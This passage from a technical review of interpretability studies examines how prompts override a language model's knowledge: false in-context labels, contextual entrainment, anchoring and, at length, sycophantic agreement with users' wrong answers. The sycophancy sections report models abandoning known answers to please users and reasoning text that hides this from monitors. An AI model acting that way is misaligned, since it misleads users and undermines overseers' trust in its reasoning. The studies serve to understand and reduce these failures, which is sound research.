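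Halawi and colleagues call this pattern overthinking, because a prediction from a middle layer is more accurate than the final one. They tested it by removing everything after a chosen layer, or only the attention heads or only the MLP blocks after it. With wrong labels, average accuracy changed as follows:

| Model (cut after layer) | Full model | Late layers removed | Late heads removed | Late MLP blocks removed |
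|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (30) | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-J (16) | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-NeoX (32) | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, the late attention heads account for nearly all of the ten-point gain. This is consistent with attention bringing in the false labels from the examples and the MLP blocks adding little harm. In GPT-NeoX, the gain is 0.9 points, less than the standard error of about 1.5 on each figure, and removing the heads alone doesn't help. The cut may have come too late. With correct labels, GPT-NeoX scored 62.2% when cut after layer 32, so by that depth wrong labels had already lowered its score by 16.1 points, out of an eventual 16.5.

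With the layers after 16 removed, GPT-J scored 64.0% with correct labels and 47.7% with wrong ones, so over half of the final gap was in place by layer 16. The later layers make accuracy worse, but the wrong labels have already degraded the state they receive. Halawi and colleagues didn't check which cases each model could classify unaided, so the percentages aren't limited to answers the model already knew.

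A rival explanation is that the model learns a new code, in which "positive" means negative, and applies it correctly. Halawi and colleagues tested this on a sentiment dataset by replacing the two labels with "A" and "B", which should have made no difference if the model treated the original labels as arbitrary symbols. With the original labels, the middle layers classified better than chance despite the wrong examples, but with the letters they did not. The ordinary meaning of "positive" evidently still influenced the prediction in those layers.

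### Heads that copy false labels

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Halawi and colleagues looked for a looser version, which finds earlier examples of the same class and copies their labels. In their toy dataset, the examples might label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport". When the new case is "beet", such a head attends to those three labels and raises the probability of "sport". They call it a false induction head and search for it with a prefix-matching score:

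$$\text{PM}^h=\sum_{i:\,c(x_i)=c(x)}\text{Att}^h(x,y_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\,c(x_i)\neq c(x)}\text{Att}^h(x,y_i)$$

Here $\text{Att}^h(x,y_i)$ is head $h$'s attention from the new case $x$ to the label $y_i$ of example $i$, $c$ is the true class, and $K$ is the number of labels. Suppose $x$ is a vegetable and there are three labels. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of other vegetables and 0.2 on the labels of the other two classes scores $0.6-0.2/2=0.5$. A head that divides its attention equally among the three classes scores 0.

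Scores stayed low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers. Halawi and colleagues then zeroed the output of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. This cut the accuracy gap by 38.9% on average over the 14 datasets and barely affected accuracy with correct labels, while removing five random heads did little. The researchers had chosen the heads using only the toy dataset, so the effect on the other tasks is good evidence that the heads' copying behaviour is general. When they applied the logit lens to the heads' output, the false label's logit was 6.5 higher than the correct label's on average, compared with almost no difference for random heads. The lens rescales a head's small contribution as if it were the whole residual stream, so this figure is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

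Removing the five heads left most of the gap in place. When only half of the labels were wrong, it closed just 15.1% of the gap on average. Some of the shortfall may come from the method, since a head's output is rarely near zero normally, and forcing it to zero can disrupt later layers. Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing the head's output with its average instead.

### Similar heads in useful work

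Removing heads that follow odd examples has a drawback, because such heads can also help a model apply a new rule from its prompt. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which a prompt gives "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and the expected answer to "3+3=" is 7. Gemma-2 (9B) got 86% of such problems right after 16 examples. The paper traced the extra step to attention heads with much the same structure as induction heads. At the final equals sign, these heads attend to the answers of the earlier examples, but they carry over a rule instead of a token. Each head contributes part of the rule. For instance, one raises the score of the number above the ordinary sum, and another lowers the score of the sum itself.

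Ye and colleagues replaced the output of six of these heads with their output on ordinary addition examples. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the output of six random heads had little effect. The original six also contributed to base-8 addition and to a task where the examples shifted every multiple-choice answer by one letter.

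The model's return to the ordinary sum suggests that early layers compute 6 and late heads change it to 7, much as GPT-J's late heads turn a partly correct classification into a wrong one. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the replacement outputs came from a prompt full of ordinary sums and could themselves have pushed the model towards 6. Ye and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy has a similar structure, in which the context induces a function that modifies beliefs, but they didn't test this.

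A model has little information to distinguish a prompt full of labelling errors from one that defines an unusual task. Disabling the attention heads that follow these labelling patterns would protect some known answers but make the model worse at learning new rules from examples.

### A user's mistaken opinion

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to a user's wrong opinion, which gives them no pattern of examples to copy. They put sentences such as "I believe the right answer is B" before multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and always named a wrong option. Seven models of similar size agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. This average includes questions the models couldn't answer anyway, so it overstates how often an opinion displaced a known answer.

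To follow the shift through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they read the logits of the four option letters with the logit lens and rescaled them into a Decision Score for each option $x$:

$$\text{DS}(x)=\frac{l_x-l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}}-l_{\text{low}}+\epsilon}$$

Here $l_x$ is the logit of option $x$, $l_{\text{low}}$ and $l_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest of the four logits, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the logits are 14, 12, 10 and 9, option A scores 1, option B scores 0.6 and option D scores 0. The rescaling makes layers easy to compare but discards the size of the top option's lead. Logits of 9.03, 9.02, 9.01 and 9.00 also give option A a score of 1, so a score from an early layer, where the logits hardly differ, may be mostly noise.

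In the first ten layers of Llama, neither the correct option nor the user's option had a clear advantage, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. Around layers 16 to 19 of 32, the user's option gained the advantage if the prompt included the opinion, and otherwise the correct option did.

The second measure was the KL divergence between the lens's predictions for the two prompts, computed at each layer over the whole vocabulary. It stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and rose sharply only towards the end. Wang, Li and colleagues infer that the model's preference shifts first and its internal representation changes more deeply in a second stage. The delay could also come from how the two measures are calculated. If the four letters together hold only 1% of the lens's probability at layer 19, swapping the scores of B and C can change the Decision Score completely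 while leaving the KL divergence almost unchanged. Both measures also come from the same lens, so the KL divergence isn't an independent check on the hidden state.

Activation patching should show where the user's opinion takes effect, but the choice of layer weakens this test. Wang, Li and colleagues patched Llama at layer 32, where they put the peak of the KL divergence, although elsewhere they place the peak near layer 23. Copying the clean state into the conflict run reduced agreement with the user by 36%, and the opposite swap raised it to 47%. However, layer 32 is Llama's last, followed only by normalisation and the output step, so swapping states at the answer position there is close to swapping the answers. Patching layers 16 to 19 would have been a far better test of whether the shift begins in that range.

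### Override, or a preference that never forms

Wang, Li and colleagues describe their result as an override of learned knowledge in the deeper layers. They also report that, when the user gives an opinion, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because an override implies that the model first preferred the correct answer. GPT-J's accuracy rose and then fell across its layers under false labels, but Llama's score for the correct letter had no comparable peak under a false opinion.

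The user's opinion may stop the model from retrieving the answer, or the model may retrieve it but never turn it into a letter. If an exam question asks what the development of an egg without fertilisation is called, and option B is "parthenogenesis", a lens that tracks only the letters would miss that word in the hidden state until the model had matched it to "B". Even on the clean prompt, the correct letter takes the lead only around layers 16 to 19, the same layers in which the user's letter takes the lead under the conflict prompt. The opinion may therefore compete with the known answer when the model selects a letter, without the correct letter having led at any earlier stage.

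Averaging could also hide a reversal. If the correct letter peaks at layer 15 on some questions and layer 20 on others, or if the model resists the user on many of them, the mean curve can look flat even when individual curves rise and fall. The Decision Score results are therefore consistent with blocked retrieval, with the correct letter losing to another letter, or with a mixture of cases. Although they are good evidence that the two runs diverge in the middle layers, they do little to show that the known answer is gone.

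### Heads that attend to the objection

The attention heads involved in sycophancy seem to draw on the part of the conversation where the disagreement occurs. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the model answers, is challenged and answers again. They trained linear probes on individual heads in Gemma-3 and compared the 32 heads that best predicted sycophancy with the 32 that predicted it worst. While the model wrote its second answer, the most predictive heads concentrated on the later part of the dialogue, while the least predictive heads spread their attention more evenly.

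Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering attention heads works well against sycophancy because heads move information between positions, and the selected heads appear to carry the user's disagreement into the next response. But they selected the heads by how well a probe could read them, and a head that attends to an objection will contain information about it whether or not the model uses that information.

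*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had already chosen attention heads by their causal effect. It used path patching, a form of activation patching that follows an effect along one route through the model, and kept the 64 heads that most influenced the output logits. Because attention patterns can be a poor guide to what a head does, it also disabled heads by replacing their output with its average. Halawi and colleagues had recommended this precaution a year earlier for false induction heads. Shapira and colleagues cite the paper among the evidence that intervening on such components reduces sycophancy.

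### Before and during written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so a preference that forms in the layers before the first word may still change. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, gave six models questions with a wrong suggestion from either the user or "a Stanford professor". Each model answered once directly and once after reasoning step by step. The table includes only the objective questions that the model had answered correctly without a suggestion, and gives the percentage on which it adopted the wrong suggestion.

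| Model | User, direct | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |

Reasoning reduced agreement in five models and increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reduction doesn't always mean the model recovered the known answer. When a user suggested an answer, the share of all Llama's answers that matched neither its original answer nor the suggestion rose from about 4% to 31% with reasoning.

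For the three open models, Feng and colleagues trained a tuned lens and measured the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of the sycophantic one. When the prompt contained a suggestion, this difference was already negative in the final layers before the model wrote the first word of its reply. An instruction to think step by step made the difference less negative before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction alone therefore changes how the model processes the prompt. The instruction to rely on its own knowledge may have had a similar effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiment.

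Feng and colleagues next cut each piece of written reasoning into ten parts. After each part, they inserted the words that introduce the final answer and measured the logit difference again. The difference moved steadily towards the suggested answer when the model ended up agreeing with the suggestion, and it moved away from that answer when reasoning corrected a sycophantic direct answer. They conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and isn't fixed by the input.

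The curves alone are weaker support for this than they look, because Feng and colleagues sorted the examples by their final answers. A group of corrected answers must end on the side of the original answer, so the sorting guarantees some movement towards it. The counts behind the groups are stronger evidence. Among the objective questions in the four groups, Qwen adopted the user's wrong suggestion on 423 when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it returned to its original answer on 332 of those (78%). The corresponding shares were 64% for Gemma and 47% for Llama. In these cases, the suggestion changed the direct answer, but the model could still recover the original one when it reasoned first.

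When models reasoned their way to a wrong suggestion on objective questions, the most common flaw in their written reasoning was inconsistency. The text supported another answer, or none, and then abruptly endorsed the suggested option. In corrected cases the text usually ignored the suggestion, so a monitor that read only the text would often miss the suggestion's effect.

### The user's endorsement or any assertion

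These experiments don't show whether the model responds to the user in particular or to any claim in its prompt. Shapira and colleagues kept the wrong answer the same and changed who asserted it. The four frontier models they tested followed credible sources more often than users, but they followed a user's unsupported belief somewhat more often than the same belief from an unnamed friend or stranger. They also adopted a source's answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and 90%. Wang, Li and colleagues had also found that models agreed more with "I believe" than with "they believe", by 13.6% on average. In their seven smaller models, however, users who claimed expertise were no more persuasive than self-declared beginners, so the effect of credentials may depend on the model or on who holds them.

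Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user and another source each endorsed a different wrong answer. They also swapped the two answers to control for one being more appealing than the other. When models changed their answer, they adopted the more trustworthy source's answer more than the user's, often by a large margin.

Another experiment tested whether the user still matters as the audience. The models were told either that the user would see the reply or that only a private grader would, and in both cases the score depended on correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by similar amounts in the two conditions. A side task, in which the best choice depended on who would see the reply, checked whether the models had registered the difference. The result is evidence against the idea that models privately keep to the known answer and misreport it to please the reader,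 at least on factual multiple-choice questions.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for shared machinery in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero. They estimated the effect of removing a weight $w$ on the loss $\ell$ of a response, a number that rises as the response becomes less probable:

$$\Delta\ell \approx -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

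Removing a weight with a high value, averaged over 512 sycophantic replies, should make such replies less likely. Of several billion weights, the 1,000 highest-ranked were removed, after excluding those that mattered most for neutral replies. None of the examples used to choose the weights contained a claim from an outside source.

After pruning, Llama deferred to users on 37.5% of new questions, down from 57.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect. Pruning also weakened Llama's response to outside sources. The next table shows the average rise in the log-odds of an asserted answer against all other options, before and after pruning.

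| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User asserts the correct answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source asserts the correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The first two rows cover questions the model had answered correctly, and the last two cover those it had got wrong. In Llama, pruning weakened useful corrections by about half and harmful shifts by 35% to 40%. In Qwen, the harmful shifts shrank more. Neither model became better at distinguishing a reliable source from a bare opinion, which fixing sycophancy would require.

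When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection with claims from reliable sources instead of users, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Two selections for sycophancy with different random samples shared 70% to 85% of their weights, so the overlap is substantial but far from complete. Some of the weights involved in sycophancy may therefore be specific to claims from users.

Pruning barely affected the models' ability to work out the meaning of arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" from a few examples. Llama's accuracy went from 90% to 88% on sentiment and from 42% to 43% on news topics. With 100 test cases per task, the test could have missed a modest loss. Still, the result suggests that accepting an assertion and inferring a rule from examples rely on partly different weights, and that the heads behind GPT-J's false labels may have little to do with agreeing with a user.

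Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three open model families after each stage of training, using three benchmarks. By the end of instruction tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training, in which developers reward the replies that people rate highly. Preference training is a common explanation for sycophancy, but it raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

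One of the benchmarks measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The base models, trained only to continue text, did so in 59% to 78% of cases. The rate fell to between 51% and 61% after instruction tuning. The base models' figures are less reliable because Yang and colleagues had to discard incoherent replies, but a model that has never received a human rating can evidently give way to an objection. Instruction tuning may still teach some deference. When Yang and colleagues scored the training data against an internal direction linked to sycophancy, the highest-scoring datasets all came from instruction tuning.

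## How words in the prompt gain probability just by appearing

In most of the experiments so far, the misleading text contained the wrong answer. A word's presence in the prompt is enough to make a model more likely to produce it. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this effect contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. For example, Llama-3.1-8B confidently completes "Greece is located on the continent of" with "Europe". When "Japan is in Asia" comes first, "Asia" gains probability, although the added sentence is true and doesn't mention Greece. Even the single word "Asia" before the sentence about Greece has this effect.

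When a model answers "Lyon" after a false sentence about France, the probability of "Lyon" may have risen partly because the word appeared in the prompt, regardless of what the sentence claimed.

### Four kinds of context

Niu and colleagues took simple facts from a public dataset and put one of four contexts before each prompt, such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". A related context is a true fact of the same type about something else, and an irrelevant context is a true fact of another type. A random context is a single word drawn from a collection of American English. A counterfactual context is a false fact about another subject, such as "On the inside, bananas are green." The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B with the first three contexts.

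| Context | Example | Repeated word, logit | Repeated word, probability | Correct answer, logit | Correct answer, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | "On the inside, bananas are white." | +4.08 | 0.5% → 3% | +0.75 | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | +4.92 | 0.008% → 0.25% | −1.23 | 38% → 35% |
| Random | "Promotion" | +4.01 | 0.03% → 0.35% | −1.17 | 38% → 34% |

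The repeated word gains at least 4 logits in every row, which multiplies its odds by about 55 against any word whose logit does not change. Niu and colleagues describe probabilities rising by 10 to 100 times. But most of these words start with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, so they are still very unlikely answers after the rise. The four other models tested, including GPT-2 XL, showed the same pattern.

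A related fact in the prompt also made the correct answer more likely, perhaps by clarifying the question. Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football" as completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of", but it favoured "Spanish" when a sentence about people speaking Russian in Russia came first.

False contexts had a stronger effect than true ones. "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" as an answer about Greece more than "Japan is in Asia" raised that of "Asia". Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment is mechanical but that meaning affects its size. Their false sentences are about a different subject from the question, so they don't create a knowledge conflict like the one between "Paris" and "Lyon".

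### The difference from induction copying

Entrainment resembles what induction heads do, but induction copying needs a cue: the token that came before the copied one has to appear again.

| Prompt | Token that gains | Is the cue repeated? |
|---|---|---|
| [A] [B] … [A] | [B] | Yes, so induction copying can act |
| [B] … [A] | [B] | No, so only entrainment can act |
| "The capital of France is Lyon. The capital of France is" | "Lyon" | Yes, so both can act |
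| "Lyon. The capital of France is" | "Lyon" | No, so only entrainment can act |

A conflict prompt that repeats the wording of the question therefore makes both kinds of copying more likely. A true parallel fact, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" before a question about the capital of China, has the same effect to a lesser degree, so only the random word rules out induction.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured how much copying remains without the cue. They selected the attention heads that most strongly copy words from the prompt, then changed sequences of the form AB…A to CB…A, which removes the repeated A that cues B. In five models, these heads kept between 7% and 26% of their direct contribution to B's logit, while heads selected for induction kept at most 4%. Most of the copying in the first group still depended on the cue, so a single head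 can copy both with and without it.

### Finding entrainment heads

Niu and colleagues looked for the attention heads behind entrainment. Testing heads one at a time can miss those that work together, so they searched for a whole set at once with a method called differentiable masking. It multiplies each head's output by a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off. Ordinary training works by small adjustments and can't handle a switch with only two positions. Each head therefore gets an adjustable number that sets its chance of being off. The method draws on-or-off settings at random from these chances and computes the adjustments as if the switches could take values in between. The model's own weights stay fixed while the search minimises

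$$\mathcal{L}=z_{\text{repeated}}-z_{\text{correct}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}p_h$$

The $z$ terms are the logits of the repeated word and the correct answer after a distracting context, $p_h$ is the probability that head $h$ is switched off, and $|H|$ is the number of heads. The first part rewards a larger lead for the correct answer. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises switching off more heads than necessary.

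The search picked 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B for questions about capitals. Across 15 types of fact, the number ranged from 30 to 110, or about 3% to 11% of the heads. The next table shows the effect on capital questions that the search had not used.

| | No context | Distracting context | Distracting context, 36 heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of correct answer over repeated word (logits) | 10.76 | 7.69 | 13.20 |
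| Average rank of repeated word | 1,757 | 38 | 1,290 |
| Average rank of correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Switching off the heads pushed the repeated word most of the way back down the ranking. It also gave the correct answer a bigger lead than it had with no context, so the intervention did more than cancel entrainment. This is unsurprising because the search rewards any increase in the lead. The bottom row shows that the correct capital stayed in first place throughout, so entrainment never caused a wrong answer on this set.

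The heads can also promote words that are not in the prompt. In one test, "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" came before a question about the capital of Nigeria. "Moscow" rose to fourth in the model's predictions, and "Berlin", which was not in the prompt, rose to second. Turning the heads off dropped "Moscow" to 68th and "Berlin" to 53rd. Some of what these heads pass on must therefore depend on the model's own associations with the sentence.

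Turning off the heads for capitals mostly had little effect on other abilities. Average accuracy on ten subjects from the MMLU exam collection fell from 56.3% to 55.5%. Accuracy on spelling correction and translation from examples fell by at most about 3 points, counting an answer as correct if it was among the model's top three. When only the top answer counted, accuracy at naming a landmark's country fell from 72% to 54.5%. Niu and colleagues set this stricter test aside because some questions have several valid answers, but that reason hardly applies to landmarks, since most are in only one country.

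The heads that the search picks vary between runs. Five further runs on capitals picked between 60 and 96 heads, and any two runs shared 32% to 55% of the heads that either had picked, compared with the 3% to 5% expected by chance. Other heads may be able to do the same job, so the list from a single run is best read as one workable set among several.

### Heads for one relation or for all

Entrainment heads look less specific to a relation, such as country and capital, than Niu and colleagues concluded from finding a different set for each type of fact. In their own transfer test, switching off the heads for capitals raised the correct answer's lead on largest cities from 8.68 to 13.27, almost as much as switching off the heads found for largest cities (13.35). For company headquarters, however, switching off the heads for capitals gave a lead of only 6.81, compared with 14.68 for the heads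 found for headquarters.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this directly on 19 relations in four families, such as attributes and parts of wholes. Every distracting context was a true parallel fact. They used only cases in which Llama-3.1-8B preferred the correct answer without context and the added fact cut its lead by at least 0.5 logits. They then measured how much of the lost lead $M$ came back when they switched off 80 heads:

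$$R=\frac{M_{\text{heads off}}-M_{\text{context}}}{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{context}}}$$

If a context cuts the lead from 6 to 2 and switching off the heads raises it to 5, then $R$ is 0.75.

| How the 80 heads were chosen | Average recovery $R$ |
|---|---|
| Search on a mixture of all relations | 1.46 |
| Search on the relation being tested | 1.40 |
| Search on that relation's family | 1.31 |
| Family search, excluding heads in the mixed set | 0.96 |
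| Heads that single-relation searches rarely picked | 0.08 |

The mixed set shared an average of 33 heads with each single-relation set, compared with about 6 expected by chance, and 75 of its 80 heads appeared in at least one of those sets. Zheng and Shi infer that the relations share a core of heads, with smaller parts that depend on the relation. The transfer results also fit this, since each set worked best on the relation it came from, less well on others in the same family, and worst outside the family. The mixed set left accuracy on undistracted questions almost unchanged, while single-relation sets lowered it more. One explanation Zheng and Shi offer is that a search on one relation also picks up heads that the model needs to recall that kind of fact.

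These recovery scores are above 1, so the intervention overshoots here too. Because each parallel fact repeats the question's wording, the shared core may include induction heads.

### Whole sentences

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measure from single words to sentences. For a context sentence $c$ and a question $q$, they averaged the rise in log-probability over the tokens of the sentence:

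$$\mathcal{E}(c)=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|}\Big[\ln P(c_i\mid c,q,c_{<i})-\ln P(c_i\mid q,c_{<i})\Big]$$

Sentences in the prompt, including false ones, became more probable as replies. But a reply's probability reflects both entrainment, where words become more probable just by appearing in the prompt, and induction copying, where the model repeats what followed the same words earlier. If the prompt contains "Tokyo is part of France" and the reply begins "Tokyo is part of", the model can copy "France" from the earlier sentence.

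Liu and Chu also let six models answer freely. The true statements in the table are about a different subject from the question, while the false ones are about the same subject, such as "Tokyo is part of France" before "Which country is Tokyo in?"

| Model | No context | Model's own answer as context | True parallel fact | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 75.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
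| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 80.8% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.0% | 57.6% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 53.2% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4% | 69.0% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 82.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

Liu and Chu stress that accuracy fell even when the context was the model's own earlier answer, but this happened in only two of the six models, and the instruction-tuned Gemma accounts for nearly all of the average drop. True parallel facts lowered accuracy more consistently, though mostly in the base models, which have no training in answering questions. Gemma's base model did worse after a true fact than after a false statement, perhaps because it was continuing a pattern in the text. Belief in what it had read would not easily explain that result.

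Switching off attention heads tests more directly how much copying matters. When the heads were chosen separately for each relation, switching them off cut the average rise in log-probability from 2.02 to 0.05, almost eliminating the pull towards repeating the sentence. Yet average accuracy after a true parallel fact rose only from 60.7% to 62.1%, compared with 77.5% without context, partly because the intervention itself lowered accuracy by 6.8 points on questions without distracting context. Switching off a smaller set, made up of heads shared by at least half of the relations, removed less of the pull but raised accuracy more, to 64.5%, so most of the lost accuracy did not return in either case.

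### Irrelevant numbers

An irrelevant number can also pull a model's estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring that psychologists have long observed in people. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studied anchoring with 100 estimation questions. Each prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that showed a number. In one example, the right answer was 27 days and the slot machine showed 15 or 49. The control prompt kept the sentence but replaced the number with a string of Xs with the same number of tokens. The model answered by giving the letter for one of nine values.

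In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a low number in the prompt moved the average estimate down by 14% of the range of options, and a high number moved it up by 20%. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate moved by only about 4% either way. The effect depends on the format. The instruction-tuned Qwen's estimates moved in the expected direction for both numbers on 66% of questions when there were nine options, but on 2% when there were two.

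The scored answer is a letter, so a higher probability for the repeated number can't directly produce the shift. The model has to connect the number with the option that contains it, but that connection could still be just a match between two identical strings of digits. Testing whether the model treats the number as a quantity would require checking whether options close to it in value also gain probability, or leaving the number itself off the list.

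Owusu and colleagues then estimated how much each connection between components contributes to the logit difference between the correct letter and the letter for the irrelevant number. They kept the top-ranked connections at their control values, gave everything else its value from the prompt with the number, and measured how much of the control result this recovered. Selecting individual connections worked much better than selecting whole heads or MLP blocks. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for low and high numbers, which suggests that both affect the answer through the same route. This route relied more on middle and late layers in Qwen models and on earlier layers in Llama models.

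### How an irrelevant sentence weakens the right answer

Entrainment explains why a repeated word becomes more probable, but not why the correct answer's logit falls after an irrelevant sentence. Kukreja and colleagues looked for attention heads that attend to such a sentence while contributing less to the correct answer. They call these intrusion heads.

When "Computers are useful" precedes a question about the capital of Germany, such a head raises the score of "Computers", but what it takes from that sentence has almost no direct effect on the score of "Berlin". The score of "Berlin" falls because the head contributes less from the question itself. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so attention to "Computers" leaves less for "Germany". The facts that the MLP blocks add at the position of "Germany" barely change. This is evidence, at least for irrelevant text, against the idea that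 the prompt erases the model's knowledge about the subject.

When Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten intrusion attention heads from attending to the context, four models recovered 57% of the accuracy they had lost to distracting material on four tasks. None of the 20 strongest intrusion heads was in the set of entrainment heads used for comparison. This is only moderate evidence that intrusion and entrainment are separate mechanisms, because such sets vary considerably between runs.

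After a short unrelated fact, the correct answer's logit fell by 1.45 on average in Llama-3.1-8B, but its lead over the best competing word shrank by only 0.28. The competing word's logit fell too, so most of the drop made little difference to which answer ranked first.

### Separating repetition from meaning

Adding a random word to the prompt tests the effect of appearance alone. A true parallel fact adds a plausible answer and a matching sentence, and a false statement adds both of these and a claim about the subject. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested all three on the Cerebras-GPT models. Its false statements concerned the subject of the question, unlike those of Niu and colleagues. The last two columns give the correct answer's lead over the repeated word with the context in place.

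| Context | Gain of repeated word, 111M model | Gain, 13B model | Lead of correct answer, 111M | Lead, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 | 5.54 | 8.24 |
| Irrelevant fact | 3.02 | 4.61 | 3.33 | 5.96 |
| True parallel fact | 7.06 | 3.90 | −4.09 | 4.37 |
| False statement about the subject | 9.69 | 2.30 | −5.53 | 1.03 |

In the smallest model, a word's appearance in the prompt boosts it less than a tenth as much as a false statement does. In the largest model the two boosts are nearly equal, so appearance alone could account for most of the rise in "Munich" after "The capital of Germany is Munich". But "Munich" comes close to overtaking the correct answer only because it was already a likely answer. Without context it trailed the correct answer by about 2 logits, while a random word trailed by more than 10. Appearing in the prompt can therefore change the answer when two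 candidates are close, but it can't make an arbitrary word the answer. Some attention heads counteract the boost by lowering the scores of words that have already appeared, which is known as copy suppression.

For complete wrong answers, Liu and Chu's accuracy figures give a rough estimate of how much of the harm from a false statement occurs without a false claim. In the base Llama-3.1-8B, a true parallel fact lowered accuracy by 34.7 points and a false statement lowered it by 57.0, so the share was about 60%. It was about a quarter in the instruction-tuned version and zero in the instruction-tuned Mistral. For the kind of models people use, then, most of the harm from a false statement seems to depend on something a parallel fact lacks. This isn't necessarily the false claim, because "Tokyo is part of France" also repeats "Tokyo" from the question, which gives induction copying a better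 cue.

Repetition can't explain why models adopt an answer more often with one prompt than another if the answer appears equally often in both. Jeripity Venkata changed only the instruction, and Shapira and colleagues changed only who vouched for the answer. Both changes affected how often models adopted it.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* identifies ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry a user's opinion. None of them met the paper's criteria for an induction head, and they showed no tendency to copy on random sequences. They also carried the opinion when the user didn't state the answer but described it in words that share no tokens with it, as if someone had written "the city where the Rhône meets the Saône" instead of "Lyon". In that case the model must have worked out which answer the user meant.

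## Attention heads that favour the remembered or the stated answer

Copying raises the score of "Lyon" when the word appears in the prompt, but models still sometimes answer "Paris". Some part of the model must be raising the score of "Paris" or lowering the score of "Lyon". To find it, researchers split the final scores into the contributions of individual attention heads.

### Scoring a single head

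The method is called direct logit attribution. It works because the final state at the last position is a sum, and each attention block's output is in turn the sum of its heads' outputs. A researcher runs the model on the conflict prompt and records the vector $a_N^{l,h}$ that head $h$ in layer $l$ adds to the residual stream at the last position $N$. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the whole state, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The last step is to subtract the known answer's score from the context answer's:

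$$\Delta^{l,h}=\big(W_U\,a_N^{l,h}\big)_{\text{Lyon}}-\big(W_U\,a_N^{l,h}\big)_{\text{Paris}}$$

A head that adds 1.5 to "Lyon" and 0.3 to "Paris" has a $\Delta$ of 1.2, so it favours the context answer. A head that subtracts 1.1 from "Lyon" and does not change "Paris" has a $\Delta$ of −1.1, so it counts as favouring the known answer even though it adds nothing to "Paris".

The score measures only a head's direct effect on the output. A head in an early layer can score close to zero and still determine the answer if later heads use its output. Most studies therefore also alter or remove the heads they find and check whether the answers change.

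### A memory head for capitals

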